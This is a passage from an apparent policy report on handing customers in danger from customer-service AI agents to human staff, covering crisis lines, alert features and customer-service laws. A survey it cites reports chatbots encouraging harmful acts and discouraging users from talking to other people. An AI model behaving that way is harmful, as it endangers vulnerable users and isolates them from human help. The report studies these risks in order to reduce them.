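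In 2019, Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock published a randomised trial on Koko, a peer-support app whose software identified posts by people in crisis and offered them crisis services. Only 21.8% of these people said they were "very likely" to use the services. Some users first went through a short automated exchange designed to overcome their reasons for not calling, which was associated with a 23% increase in the use of crisis services. Fewer than half of the participants answered the follow-up questions, so the real gain could be smaller. Still, having an AI agent ask "Is anything putting you off calling?" adds perhaps a minute to the conversation, and a worker may also learn from the answer what kind of help the customer would accept.

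### Connecting the customer directly

On the phone, a worker can make a warm transfer. She asks the customer whether he would like to talk to a crisis counsellor and what she may tell the counsellor. Then she calls the crisis line with him still connected, waits in the queue with him, and introduces him in a sentence or two that he can hear and correct. She stays on the call until the counsellor takes over, so he still has someone to talk to if nobody answers.

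Chat makes this harder because the company and the crisis line use separate chat systems. The worker can offer to phone him, or keep the chat open while he texts the crisis line. Ursula Whiteside, the psychologist Frances interviewed, proposes that chatbots similarly offer to connect the user to 988, the US crisis line, and suggest ways to lower his stress while he is on the line.

A transfer may also reach a counsellor far from the customer. GAO, which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, reports that as of March 2026 the 988 system generally routed calls to a centre near the caller but routed texts and chats by area code or zip code. A customer who lives in Oregon but has an Ohio number may text a counsellor in Ohio, who can listen just as well but knows less about help near the customer. The government plans to fix this for texts by April 2027. The same problem could arise when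 a worker in Arizona calls 988 for a customer in Maine, and a company can check this with 988 before it adopts the procedure.

Warm transfers are popular in health care, but the evidence for them is weaker than one might expect. In 2015, D'Onofrio and colleagues published a randomised trial with 329 opioid-dependent patients in a US emergency department. Staff gave one group a list of treatment services. They gave a second group a short motivational interview, contacted a service directly, and arranged transport. Thirty days later, 37% of the first group and 45% of the second were in treatment, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a third group, which started medication in the emergency department, 78% were in treatment.

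A warm transfer to a crisis line might do better than this, because staying on the phone for another minute is a much smaller step than joining a treatment programme. No trial seems to have tested such a transfer in customer service. The third group's result suggests that the worker should start helping while the customer is still with her, as the suicide protocol requires, and not treat the transfer as the help.

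### Whether 988 answers

The US introduced the 988 number in July 2022. GAO counts about 19.1 million calls, texts and chats up to September 2025. Over that period, monthly calls grew by about 87%, texts by 260% and chats by 23%. The share of calls that counsellors answered rose, while the shares for texts and chats fluctuated, as did waiting times. Nextgov's *National crisis and support hotline operations remained consistent despite staffing cuts* (2026) adds that the average wait for calls was steady in fiscal 2025, but waits for texts and chats varied widely. This is a problem for AI handoffs, because a customer who is already typing will probably prefer to continue by text or chat.

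*2024 Performance Metrics* (2024) illustrates these rates with national figures for February 2024, which exclude the separate line for veterans.

| | Calls | Chats | Texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts | 302,964 | 54,746 | 71,664 |
| Abandoned before an answer | 11% | 9% | 0.2% |
| Average time to answer | 32 seconds | 56 seconds | 70 seconds |

An average wait of half a minute is better than most companies manage, but the 11% of calls that are abandoned amount to more than 1,100 a day. Some of those callers will have rung again and got through, and others may have lost their nerve within seconds, so the figure doesn't show how many people went without help. Almost no texts count as abandoned, perhaps because someone who stops looking at their phone has no call to hang up.

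Performance also varies by state. In Alabama, counsellors within the state answered 93% of calls in June 2026, after an average of 17 seconds, up from 68% after 46 seconds in July 2022, according to the Alabama Department of Mental Health's *988* (2026). Calls that nobody in the state picks up can go to a national backup centre, which may have answered some of the other 7%. 988 Lifeline's *In-State KPI Report July 2026* (2026) lists the number of contacts abandoned, the number sent to the backup centre and the average wait for every state. A company can use the figures for the states where its customers live to decide how long a worker should expect to stay on the line.

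One company's referrals will hardly affect 988, but referrals from the big chatbots could. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) estimates that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT. If one in twenty of them contacted 988, it would receive 50,000 contacts a week on top of the roughly 113,000 it has averaged since 2022. The real increase would be smaller because many of those users live outside the US. Better referral would still require more counsellors, and Whiteside wants the chatbot companies to help pay for them.

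### What a crisis call achieves

*An Evaluation of Crisis Hotline Outcomes* (Gould, Kalafat and colleagues, 2007) is probably the best-known follow-up study. The researchers assessed 1,085 suicidal callers to eight US centres at the start and end of the call. Callers were less suicidal by the end, and among the 380 interviewed later, hopelessness and psychological pain kept falling over the following weeks.

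The study had no control group, so it can't show how much of the callers' improvement came from the call. People ring when they feel at their worst, and many would have felt somewhat better a few hours later anyway. The study can show that seriously suicidal people do ring, that they tend to feel better by the end of the call, and which of them are still in danger. Callers who still intended to die at the end of the call were the most likely to be suicidal later, though the 65% who weren't interviewed again may have been doing worse than the rest.

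Researchers can't leave some suicidal callers unanswered to create a control group, so the nearest thing to an experiment is the ASIST trial, in which callers did better with counsellors who had taken an extra course. This suggests that counsellors' behaviour affects how callers feel, and that callers' improvement isn't all due to the passage of time. The evidence is indirect and concerns mood rather than survival. OpenAI tells users on its helpline page that talking to a counsellor "can stop people from acting on suicidal thoughts". That is very likely true of some callers, but no trial seems to have shown that crisis lines reduce suicide attempts.

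Companies should still refer customers, because a call places little burden on the customer and the evidence, though weak, points to a benefit. That evidence isn't strong enough for a company to assume that a customer it refers is protected.

### Calling the emergency services

A customer who has taken an overdose or can hardly breathe needs an ambulance, and a crisis line would only delay it. Dialling 911 from a US contact centre reaches the dispatcher for the centre's area, so the company needs a way to reach the dispatcher for the customer's area. Whoever makes the call should say that this is a medical emergency and whether anyone has a weapon, because this affects whether police come too.

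A person should make this decision, however good the detector is. In the earlier example with 10,000 chats a day, a system that called an ambulance for every alarm would make 110 needless calls a day.

OpenAI chose a different limit. In 2025, before it introduced parental controls, the company said that ChatGPT did not report self-harm to the police "given the uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions", LAist reported. (A separate rule, the one in dispute over Tumbler Ridge, covers threats to other people.) The argument is weaker for a bank or a phone company, because customers don't usually confide in it and it often has an address where it can send help.

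### Alerting someone the customer has chosen

In May 2026 OpenAI began to offer adults a feature called Trusted Contact. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how it works:

1. The user names one adult in the settings, and that person has a week to accept.
2. Automated systems look for talk of self-harm that suggests serious danger.
3. If they find it, ChatGPT tells the user that it may alert the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch first and suggests opening lines.
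4. A small team of specially trained people reviews the case, with the aim of finishing in under an hour.
5. If the reviewers also see a serious concern, the contact gets a short message.

The message names the user, says that suicide came up in a worrying way, and asks the contact to check in. It contains nothing from the chat. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises contacts to ask directly about suicide, to try another way if they can't get through, and to call emergency services if the danger is immediate.

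An hour may be soon enough for the man who won't need his phone after the weekend, but it is far too long for someone who has swallowed pills. The contact may also not see the message until morning. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* states that the feature is not an emergency service and is limited to personal ChatGPT accounts, so a bank that builds an AI agent on an OpenAI model would have to set up something similar itself.

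OpenAI has published no results. A spokesperson told NPR that the company had seen "good adoption" but gave no numbers. Outsiders don't know how many alerts have gone out, how many arrived within the hour, or whether any helped. The feature is also easy to miss. NPR's reporter uses ChatGPT, but the app had never notified her or her editor about it. When a colleague asked the chatbot about the feature by voice, it first suggested she was thinking of another app.

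People who have lived with suicidal thoughts told Whiteside's team in focus groups that they would like to choose a contact while thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide-prevention clinic, doubts that people who have never told anyone about such thoughts will name a contact, because they often believe they are a burden. The chosen contact can also be a cause of the crisis. In 40% of the accounts that Ajmani and Nguyen collected, the crisis began with a distressing event in a relationship, and one respondent's only support was the boyfriend who had caused it.

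Trusted Contact builds on alerts that OpenAI already sends to parents of teenage users. Common Sense Media, which campaigns for safer technology for children, tested those alerts by having testers pose as teenagers on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's. The testers wrote openly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for five minutes to an hour, and no parent got an alert. Two other accounts, which testers had used for weeks, produced four alerts. Two arrived within the hour, one after three hours and one after three days.

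OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts to parents work. The Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026) quotes OpenAI's claim that most of the testing may have ended too early. Common Sense Media answers that some of the accounts had been linked for longer. It concludes that alerts depend on a history of worrying chats rather than on how serious any one chat is. But the two accounts with a history had also been linked for weeks and were paid, while the new accounts were free, so the test can't separate these explanations. Repeating it with free accounts that had been linked for a week and used only for homework would come close to separating them.

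Other providers' responses range from much faster to nonexistent. In Common Sense Media's tests of mental health apps made for teenagers, similar disclosures led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. Wysa, a popular AI therapy app, has no human oversight when something goes wrong, according to Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens*. Two more apps, Earkick and Youper, disappeared from app stores during the tests without referring users elsewhere.

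Even a fast alert could do harm if it goes to the wrong person. One of the invented teenagers in the ChatGPT test had lost her mother and lived with an abusive father. For a real girl in her position, a call to him within 15 minutes could be worse than no alert.

Customer service has a precedent for trusted contacts in fraud cases. Since 2018, US brokerage firms have had to ask customers to name someone the firm may call if it suspects financial exploitation. A bank could offer the pensioner the same option. A phone company should be much more careful with the woman on the family plan, because her account may still list her husband as the person to call.

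### The case against automatic referral

Some customers don't want a referral because they fear it will bring the police. Whiteside says many people hide suicidal thoughts because they expect judgement or think they will lose control of their choices. Her coalition has asked AI companies to avoid "carceral responses", which rely on police and confinement. The fear has some basis. In a 2016 study of 491 calls from people at imminent risk, counsellors on the main US network sent emergency services without the caller's cooperation about a quarter of the time.

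Those were the most dangerous calls, however. The federal agency responsible for 988 has said that fewer than 2% of contacts involve emergency services. A worker can honestly tell a customer that a visit is unlikely, but she shouldn't promise that nobody will come. She can also offer a choice of services, such as Trans Lifeline, whose policy is not to call the police without the caller's consent.

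Transfers to crisis lines also raise privacy concerns. *When Help Isn't Fully Human* (Neville, 2025) describes how Crisis Text Line, a US charity, shared anonymised conversations with Loris.ai, a company it had created to develop customer service software. The charity ended the arrangement after a public outcry in 2022. One of the volunteer counsellors Neville interviewed there had pasted parts of real conversations into ChatGPT to get ideas for replies. A company can't control what a crisis line does with its records, but it can read the line's privacy policy before recommending it and avoid passing on anything without the customer's agreement unless his life is in danger.

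Customers may also feel that the company is getting rid of them. One of Ajmani and Nguyen's respondents grew frustrated because the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", and went to sleep without calling. After the chat, however, 20% of respondents sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend or relative. The survey had no comparison group, so it can't show that the chatbot caused this, but it suggests that people can dislike helplines and still want other human help.

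The experts in that study would want the AI to prepare the user for the next step, for example by asking who he might go to tomorrow or helping him practise what to say. A customer service AI could do a little of this while the user waits for a worker to join. It should offer the helpline once, explain what happens on a call, and continue the conversation if he says no.

These objections are reasons against referrals that happen automatically or end the conversation. The company should still give a crisis line number, since a customer who doesn't want it can ignore it. When someone may die within the hour, the company should send help even if they object.

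### What stays with the company

A crisis counsellor can't cancel a late fee, and OpenAI's helpline page warns users that crisis lines aren't designed for legal or financial problems. Those problems are most of what drives a customer to despair about a bill. If the customer feels calmer after the call but gets a final demand in the post the next day, the company has undone part of the counsellor's work.

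The worker should therefore deal with the account before she closes the case, and preferably before she transfers the customer:

- *Debt.* Pause collection, including letters and calls already in the system. Set a date for a staff member to review the pause, so that it doesn't simply run out.
- *Fraud.* Keep the hold in place and try to recover anything the pensioner has already sent. A police report doesn't do either.
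- *Disconnection.* Keep the service running. The man who wants to cancel his phone contract may need that phone when a counsellor or doctor tries to reach him on Monday.
- *Abuse.* Keep the limits on contact in force after the woman has spoken to a specialist helpline, because her husband can still open the post.
- *Medical emergency.* Find out whether other customers have inhalers from the same faulty batch.

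One named person should be responsible for these tasks. Crisis lines keep calls confidential, so the company won't hear from the counsellor how the call went. If the customer has agreed to be contacted, the named person should call or message him the next day, ask whether he got through to the crisis line, and then tell him what has happened to his bill.

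## What laws on human customer service require

The law mostly doesn't require companies to give their staff the time, training and powers to handle dangerous cases. The new American laws and proposals on customer service chatbots cover only whether a customer who asks for a person reaches one. Some European laws also cover what that person must know or be able to do, but they rarely apply to a shop's or a phone company's AI agent.

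| Law | Access | Time | Competence | Authority | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 1609, in force from January 2027 | A person on request, in business hours | 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day | No rule | No rule | No rule |
| New York City, proposed October 2026 | One-step transfer, or directions for reaching a person another way | No fixed limit | No rule | No rule | Records for inspectors, not for staff |
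| Spain, Law 10/2025 | A person on request | 95% of calls in under three minutes, on average | Staff training | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| EU directive on distance financial services, applied since June 2026 | A person on request, mainly before the customer signs | No fixed limit | Must speak the language of the contract information | No rule | No rule |
| GDPR Article 22, applied since 2018 | A person, after certain fully automated decisions | Normally one month | Able to reassess the decision | Able to change it | All relevant data |
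| EU AI Act, Article 26(2), not yet applied | No right for customers | No rule | Competence and training | Authority | No specific rule |

For GDPR Article 22, the entries on competence, authority and context come from official guidance, not from the article itself.

### What California's AB 1609 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1609, the Right to Human Customer Service Act, on 28 September 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), covers businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue across the United States. It protects customers whose account address is in California.

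During its regular business hours, such a business must let customers ask for a person on every channel where it offers service. It must make a good-faith effort either to connect them within 15 minutes or to give them a specific appointment within one business day. Once a person has answered, the business must try to keep each hold to 15 minutes and the total time in holds and queues to an hour. It may not present its chatbot as a human. Businesses subject to the state's rule on pharmacists' consultations can instead return a call within one business hour.

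These duties begin only when a customer asks for a person. A company could therefore comply with AB 1609 and still miss customers who need a person but don't ask for one, such as a pensioner who is on another line with a fraudster, or a man who says he won't need his phone after the weekend and may be suicidal.

The duties also apply only during regular business hours. The definition of that term refers to ten hours a day, five days a week, or eight hours a day, seven days a week. A company on either schedule would have to make a person available to customers for 50 or 56 of the 168 hours in a week, about a third of the time.

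The appointment option is a bigger weakness. The text appears to let the company choose between a connection and an appointment, so a bank could offer to call tomorrow when a customer is worried about a payment in progress. An earlier version would have protected customers better. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026), an analysis of the 14 April version, lists three duties that were later removed. Companies would have had to estimate the wait, let the customer choose between a person as soon as feasible and a later appointment, and let the customer choose text, email or phone. The last duty would have let the woman on the family plan refuse a phone call that her husband might notice.

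A customer can also wait a long time after reaching someone. If the one-hour cap doesn't count the first wait, a company could keep a customer waiting 75 minutes, with 15 in the queue and 60 on hold, without breaking any limit.

### Who is exempt

AB 1609 doesn't apply to phone and water services that comply with certain orders of the state's utilities regulator. Two of the four invented customers, the man with the phone contract and the woman on the family plan, are dealing with a phone company, so the law may not help them. The law also exempts credit bureaus, lines that serve only other businesses, and hospitals when they communicate about care, appointments or bills.

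The definition of "services" excludes services with a free option, at least for the free part. The 15-minute limit doesn't apply to requests by email, web form or voicemail. A company doesn't have to open a channel that it didn't offer on 1 January 2027.

A business isn't liable if an emergency or an outage of its computer or phone systems prevents it from complying. The exemption is fair to a company that couldn't have foreseen the failure, but it removes the legal pressure to comply just when more people may be in danger.

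### How five minutes became 15

The bill's original limit was much stricter. In January 2026, Assemblymember Zbur's office (2026) announced that the bill would require large businesses to provide a live representative within five minutes of a request, in chat or by phone. The March version also limited each hold to five minutes and total hold time to ten.

A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called these limits "nonstarters" in a letter of 9 April. CalChamber (2026) said the limits would rush staff, cause mistakes and endanger customers' data. It also objected to an apparent requirement that every covered business offer service by phone.

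The 14 April version of AB 1609 had a 15-minute limit, which companies only had to make a good-faith effort to meet. The limit was originally five minutes, according to the official summaries reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026). The amendments that raised it also removed a duty to maintain a complaints process for customers who couldn't reach anyone. By late June, companies could offer an appointment within one business day instead of an immediate connection.

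The earlier queueing example, with 12 transfers an hour that take 20 minutes each, shows roughly what the stricter limit would have required. The table shows the share of customers who reach a person in time.

| Staff | Within 15 minutes | Within 5 minutes | Within 3 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 74% | 57% | 52% |
| 6 | 94% | 83% | 79% |
| 7 | 99% | 94% | 91% |
| 8 | 99.7% | 98% | 97% |

The company needs seven staff to reach at least 95% of customers within 15 minutes, and eight to do so within five minutes. The extra worker is a real cost, but the five-minute limit is still feasible. Eight staff would also be enough to meet Spain's three-minute limit.

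The calculation assumes a steady average flow, but the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, argued in *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (March 2026) that a five-minute limit doesn't allow for routine changes in demand, and that companies use chatbots partly to cope with those changes. A good-faith standard alone could have dealt with this objection by excusing companies that staff properly for their usual peaks. Legislators relaxed both the standard and the limit.

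### Any live person will do

AB 1609 defines a customer service agent as a natural person who provides customer service or support as an employee, contractor or representative of the business. The definition doesn't mention training, experience or authority, so a business could apparently meet the 15-minute limit with a new recruit who can only take messages.

In a second letter, dated 15 June, the business coalition also asked whether any live representative would do, or only someone with the right skills, such as a fraud specialist (CalChamber, 2026). It warned that companies might count transferring a customer to whoever was available as compliance, even if the customer then needed further transfers. The enacted text doesn't answer this directly, but its broad definition suggests that any live representative would do.

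AB 1609 lets a company start with an ordinary worker and bring in a specialist later, but it doesn't require the basic training that makes this safe. Its only indirect requirement is that "escalation queues" count towards the hour of waiting the company is allowed, so waiting for a specialist or a supervisor's permission uses up part of that hour.

### Whether a time limit makes service worse

The Chamber's best-known objection is that time limits encourage staff to keep calls short. Its April letter gives the example of a caller who claims to be the executor of a dead customer's estate and wants to transfer a pension. Staff have to confirm the death and the caller's identity and legal authority, and a fraudster benefits if they rush.

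The enacted limits apply to waiting time, so staff can talk to a customer for as long as they like. Time on hold while staff check documents counts toward the limit, but 15 minutes is enough for many checks, and staff can arrange to call back for longer ones. The remaining time pressure comes from the queue, and having enough staff would relieve it.

The April version had an exemption for cases where strict time limits might increase fraud, unauthorised access or financial harm. Legislators were right to drop it. Nearly every call to a bank carries some risk of fraud, so banks could have used the exemption to avoid the limits almost entirely.

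The Chamber's June letter makes a stronger argument about triage. If the same time limit applies to every customer, a company is less free to answer urgent cases first, because people with billing questions may then wait past the limit. However, the company can keep staff free for emergencies by offering appointments to customers with routine questions. This option is very useful, but it is dangerous if a company uses it for all customers, including those with urgent cases.

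The industry group InternetWorks objected that offering an AI chatbot to even a few users could oblige a company to provide human support to all its users, including those on a free service. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026) quotes the objection, but the enacted definition of services seems to resolve most of it. BSA, which represents business software companies, complained that to qualify for the exemption, firms would have to build separate channels for their business customers. This could be a real cost, but it has little to do with protecting people in danger.

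### The sponsors' case

District 9 of the Communications Workers of America, a union that represents customer service staff, sponsored the bill. The union argues that people who can't reach a person may lose access to services they depend on for their health, employment and basic needs. In May, Assemblymember Zbur's office (2026) gave medication, health care and utility accounts as examples. The union also says openly that it wants to protect its members' jobs.

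The committees' evidence is mostly about frustration. The Assembly committee cites a white paper by the polling company Ipsos, in which 85% of respondents said they usually need a human to solve their problem and 35% said chatbots solve problems effectively. These figures support a right to ask for a person, but they don't measure how often anyone is harmed because nobody answers.

A company's survey of 594 consumers, quoted by the Senate committee, also suggests that many customers will leave before the 15-minute limit expires. In the survey, 81% said they would rather wait a minute or more for a person than talk to an AI assistant at once, but at most 28% of that group said they would wait longer than five minutes. People may act differently when they need help.

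### Who enforces it

Only public prosecutors can bring a case under AB 1609. The penalty is up to $5,000 for a first violation and up to $10,000 for each later one. The text doesn't specify whether each customer who waits too long counts as a separate violation. For a thousand customers, the maximum penalty would be about $10 million if each counts separately, but $5,000 if they count together as one first violation, which is 0.001% of the revenue of the smallest business the law covers. The Chamber had asked legislators to rule out counting by customer or by call, but the enacted text rules out neither.

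A company meets the good-faith requirement if it uses "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" that it designed and intended to comply with the law. Earlier versions of the bill would have let the state's attorney general write regulations, which could have clarified that phrase. Legislators removed that power, so the courts will probably have to decide what it means. A company has a good case if it staffs for 95% of its usual traffic. Its case is weaker if it has five staff and a quarter of its customers wait more than 15 minutes, unless it offers them all appointments.

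Prosecutors may also struggle to find violations. In March, the Reason Foundation pointed out that the bill didn't require companies to record response times, so the attorney general would have to rely on complaints. The enacted law still has no such requirement, and it also drops the complaints process. The foundation proposed judging companies by whether customers get their problems resolved, regardless of who resolves them. That standard would work well for refunds but poorly for safety, because a company could count a suicidal customer's case as resolved once his phone contract was cancelled.

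AB 1609 doesn't itself let customers sue. According to a National Law Review article on the enacted law, they may still try to sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows claims over business practices that break other laws.

### New York City's proposal

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed a customer service rule on 20 October 2026. It would cover phone menus and simple scripted chatbots as well as AI agents. The rule's definition of customer service includes fraud claims, billing and cancellations, the National Law Review reports.

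Under a New York proposal, a business would have to let customers transfer to a person in a single step, such as pressing a button or saying "agent". Customers wouldn't have to go through more automated steps or give a reason, according to Infobae's *Nueva York propone frenar los “bucles sin salida”* (2026) (in Spanish). A company could not lawfully make a customer accept the same offer four times, as happened to Amy Pollick. A business that failed to provide a route to a person would be presumed to have acted deceptively, though it could try to rebut that presumption.

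If nobody is free, or the queue is unreasonably long, the business could instead tell the customer how else to get help. The options Infobae lists include opening hours, a phone number, a live chat, an email address, a form, and a chance to leave a message with a deadline for the reply. An email address is acceptable when a parcel is late but useless to a customer who has taken an overdose.

Gold (2026) reports in *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot 'doom loops' in New York* that a proposal would require businesses to connect people to a human quickly if a chatbot can't do what they ask. The proposal sets no fixed time limit. Sundaram reports that it requires automated systems to help in a "reasonable and timely manner", and customers would get an estimate of the wait.

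The city's proposal has stronger evidence requirements than California's law. According to PYMNTS, businesses would have to keep logs for three years showing whether each automated conversation offered a transfer, whether the customer used it, and what happened next. An inspector could use the logs to count how many customers who asked for a person were transferred, queued or sent elsewhere. The logs would give much less information about customers who were in danger but never asked for a person.

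A three-year record can also preserve a disclosure of abuse that the customer wants deleted. The city could reduce this risk by allowing businesses to delete the text and keep only the facts about the transfer.

Steven Fulop, who heads the business group Partnership for New York City, asks how anyone will decide whether a chatbot has really solved a problem. This is a good question about the proposed ban on advertising customer service and then giving irrelevant or wrong answers. The single-step transfer avoids the problem because the customer decides when to use it. Adam Levitin's doubt about workers who lack authority is harder to address, since the published summaries include no requirement that the person who answers have any authority.

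The rule wouldn't cover companies under exclusive federal jurisdiction, such as national banks and airlines. It therefore wouldn't help a New Yorker whose national bank uses a chatbot to keep customers from reaching staff, even though the rule's definition of customer service includes fraud claims. It is unclear whether the rule would cover state-chartered banks.

Fines would be $525 for a first violation, $1,050 for a second and $3,500 for a third or later one within two years of an earlier penalty. Private lawsuits could cost companies far more under a separate bill, the POWER Act, which would let consumers and some non-profits sue over unlawful business practices, with statutory penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

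As of late October the rule was still a proposal with no effective date. The National Law Review gives 19 November as the hearing date, while Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026), published on 30 October, gives 18 December. The city may have postponed the hearing. In both sources, comments are due on the day of the hearing.

### Spain's three minutes

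Spain has a stricter time limit than either American measure. Law 10/2025 on customer service took effect in late December 2025 and gave companies a year to adapt. It covers large companies and providers of basic services such as electricity and telecommunications. They must answer 95% of phone requests for personal attention in under three minutes on average, and they may not rely only on automated answers when a customer asks for a person.

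This kind of target has an advantage over a limit for each call, because a company can answer a few customers late without breaking the law. But the 5% answered late can include a customer in danger, and the target gives the company no incentive to answer that customer first. The words "on average" also make the rule harder to interpret, since a company could offset a few very long waits with very short ones.

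The law requires companies to train their customer service staff, which neither American measure does. It treats training as a matter of service and doesn't prescribe a protocol for suicide or domestic abuse, so a worker could know every tariff and still not know what to ask the man who is cancelling his contract. A regulator could still use the general duty to train as a basis for more specific requirements, such as a half-day course on the main risk categories.

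### European Union law

The European Commission's proposal for a Digital Fairness Act, dated 11 November 2026, includes a right to human contact. The proposal doesn't bind companies yet, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments can still change or remove the right. The closest existing rule that applies widely is Article 12 of the Digital Services Act, which requires online intermediaries, such as marketplaces and social networks, to give users a way to contact them that doesn't rely only on automated tools. Article 12 sets no time limit and doesn't cover the customer service of an ordinary bank or phone company.

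Financial services have a more specific rule. Under Directive 2023/2673, which member states have had to apply since 19 June 2026, a consumer who deals with an online tool such as a chatbot can ask for human intervention before signing a contract. After signing, the right applies only "in justified cases". The staff member must use the language in which the consumer received the pre-contract information.

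The directive is mainly meant to help people understand what they are buying. If the pensioner were opening an account with an EU bank through a chatbot, she could insist on talking to a person, but she already has an account and wants to raise her transfer limit. A fraud in progress would seem an obvious justified case, but she would have to ask for a person, and the fraudster has told her nothing is wrong.

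Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. When a contract or the person's consent allows a company to make such a decision, the person has the right to have a human intervene, to give their own view and to contest the result. A customer may have these rights if a company's AI agent rejects his payment plan and the rejection leads to something serious, such as losing his electricity.

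The official guidance on Article 22 of the GDPR, which European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, is unusually close to what a safe handoff needs. A reviewer must have the authority and ability to change the decision, and must assess all the relevant data, including anything the person adds. A company can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve the machine's decisions without any real influence on them, so a worker who only passes on the AI agent's rejection would not count as a reviewer.

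The right has two limits in customer service. First, it applies only to decisions, and most dangerous conversations don't contain one. The man who mentions the weekend gets what he asked for, so he has nothing to contest. Second, the company normally has a month to respond, which may be soon enough to review a rejected loan but is too late for a customer who needs help the same night because the rejection has left them in despair.

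### Why the AI Act mostly leaves customer service out

Article 26(2) of the EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring the conditions for effective oversight. It requires organisations that use a high-risk AI system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet.

This duty won't cover most customer service bots even once it applies, because the Act classifies systems largely by their use. Its list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness, pricing their life or health insurance, deciding who gets public benefits, and sorting emergency calls. Answering questions about a phone bill isn't on the list. The creditworthiness entry excludes systems that detect financial fraud, such as a bank's fraud alarm.

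An AI agent could fall under the rules if it did one of the listed jobs during a chat, such as assessing a loan application. Otherwise, the main duty to customers is to make clear that they are talking to an AI system.

Even if Article 26(2) covered every AI system used in customer service, the person it requires to oversee each system may never talk to a customer. A bank could appoint a well-trained overseer with the power to switch off its loan assistant, and its customers would still have no right to reach her.

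A legislator could cover customer service by applying the wording of Article 26(2) to staff who receive handoffs. A proportionate version would require competence, training and authority only for those who take safety handoffs, so that a small shop wouldn't have to train someone to oversee questions about parcels. It would also have to require that such a person be available within a stated time, since qualified staff may be off duty when a handoff occurs.

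### The gap next to companion chatbots

Some laws require AI systems to respond to suicidal users. California's SB 243 became law on 13 October 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB243*, 2025) and has applied since January 2026. It covers companion chatbots, defined as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must have a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts and self-harm, including referring the user to a crisis service, and must publish its details.

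SB 243 excludes bots that a business uses only for customer service. New York State's law on AI companions has a similar exclusion. Legislators were worried about people, especially children, who become attached to a chatbot and confide in it, and few people become attached to a customer service bot. A broader law would also have covered thousands of shops whose bots only track parcels.

But people in danger don't consider legal definitions when they choose where to disclose it. If the man who won't need his phone after the weekend wrote the same words to a companion chatbot, SB 243 would require its operator to have a protocol for suicidal thoughts, but it doesn't require one from the phone company. AB 1609 doesn't solve this, because it requires access to a person only when the customer asks, and it may exempt phone companies.

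The argument for keeping the exclusion is that danger is rare in customer service, so most of a detector's alarms would be false, and a small business doesn't have enough staff to handle them. A narrower duty would cost much less. It could require large companies to publish what their AI agent does when a customer discloses suicidal thoughts, abuse, fraud or a medical emergency, which staff role takes over, and the hours when someone in that role is on duty.

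Extending SB 243 would achieve less, because its protocol can end with a referral. The man would see a crisis line's number, which many people never use, and the phone company would still not be required to have anyone talk to him.

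## How to tell whether handoffs reduce harm

Hardly any of these laws require a company to show that its handoffs protect anyone, so a company that wants to know has to measure it. The transfer rate and the satisfaction score, which it already has and will probably start with, don't show whether customers in danger are safer.

### Why transfer rates and satisfaction scores mislead

The transfer rate is the share of conversations that go to a person. The detector in the earlier example transfers 119 of 10,000 chats a day and catches nine of the ten real cases. If the company transferred 119 random chats a day instead, the transfer rate would still be 1.2%, but staff would see a real case only about once every eight days.

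A falling handoff rate is also hard to interpret. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), a developer's account of AI agents that speak to patients by phone, reports that escalations fell from 3.4% of calls in June 2025 to 0.77% in August. The error rate for escalation fell from 0.32% to 0.07%. If both are shares of all calls, there was about one error for every 11 escalations in both months. If the errors were needless transfers, this would mean the agents' judgement had not improved, but if they were missed escalations, the drop in errors would be a large improvement.

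Danger to customers barely affects average satisfaction scores because it is so rare. If ten of 10,000 ratings came from customers in danger, and all ten gave one star instead of five, the average would fall by only 0.004 stars.

People at risk may also be satisfied with a service that harms them. Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, surveyed 202 US adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI chatbots for emotional support. Of these, 75% often found the conversations helpful, and only 3% often found them harmful. Yet 54% reported at least one dangerous chatbot behaviour, such as encouraging something harmful or discouraging them from talking to other people. The share was 44% among people without active suicidal thoughts, 67% among those with them, and 90% among the 21 who had been psychiatric inpatients in the past year. People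 with active suicidal thoughts reported about the same benefits as everyone else, so asking only about benefits would not have revealed their greater exposure to dangerous behaviour. The findings rely on participants' recollections, which nobody checked against transcripts.

### Six measures

Each of these measures needs a stated denominator, because a company can improve most of them by leaving out the customers it failed.

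| Measure | Count | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Missed escalations | Conversations with real danger that never went to a person | All conversations with real danger |
| Time to a competent person | Customers whom someone trained for that danger answered within the time limit | All customers in danger, including those nobody answered |
| Customers lost in transfer | Customers who left before a person answered | All safety handoffs that the AI agent started |
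| Repeated disclosures | Customers whom staff asked for something already in the context record | Safety handoffs that a person accepted |
| Missing authority | Cases in which the worker couldn't take the protective step in time | Cases that needed such a step |
| Harm at follow-up | Customers who came to harm | All customers in danger, with those the company couldn't reach shown separately |

Evaluators should measure response time from the first message that shows danger. If they measure it from the transfer, an AI agent that takes twenty minutes to detect an overdose looks as fast as one that detects it immediately.

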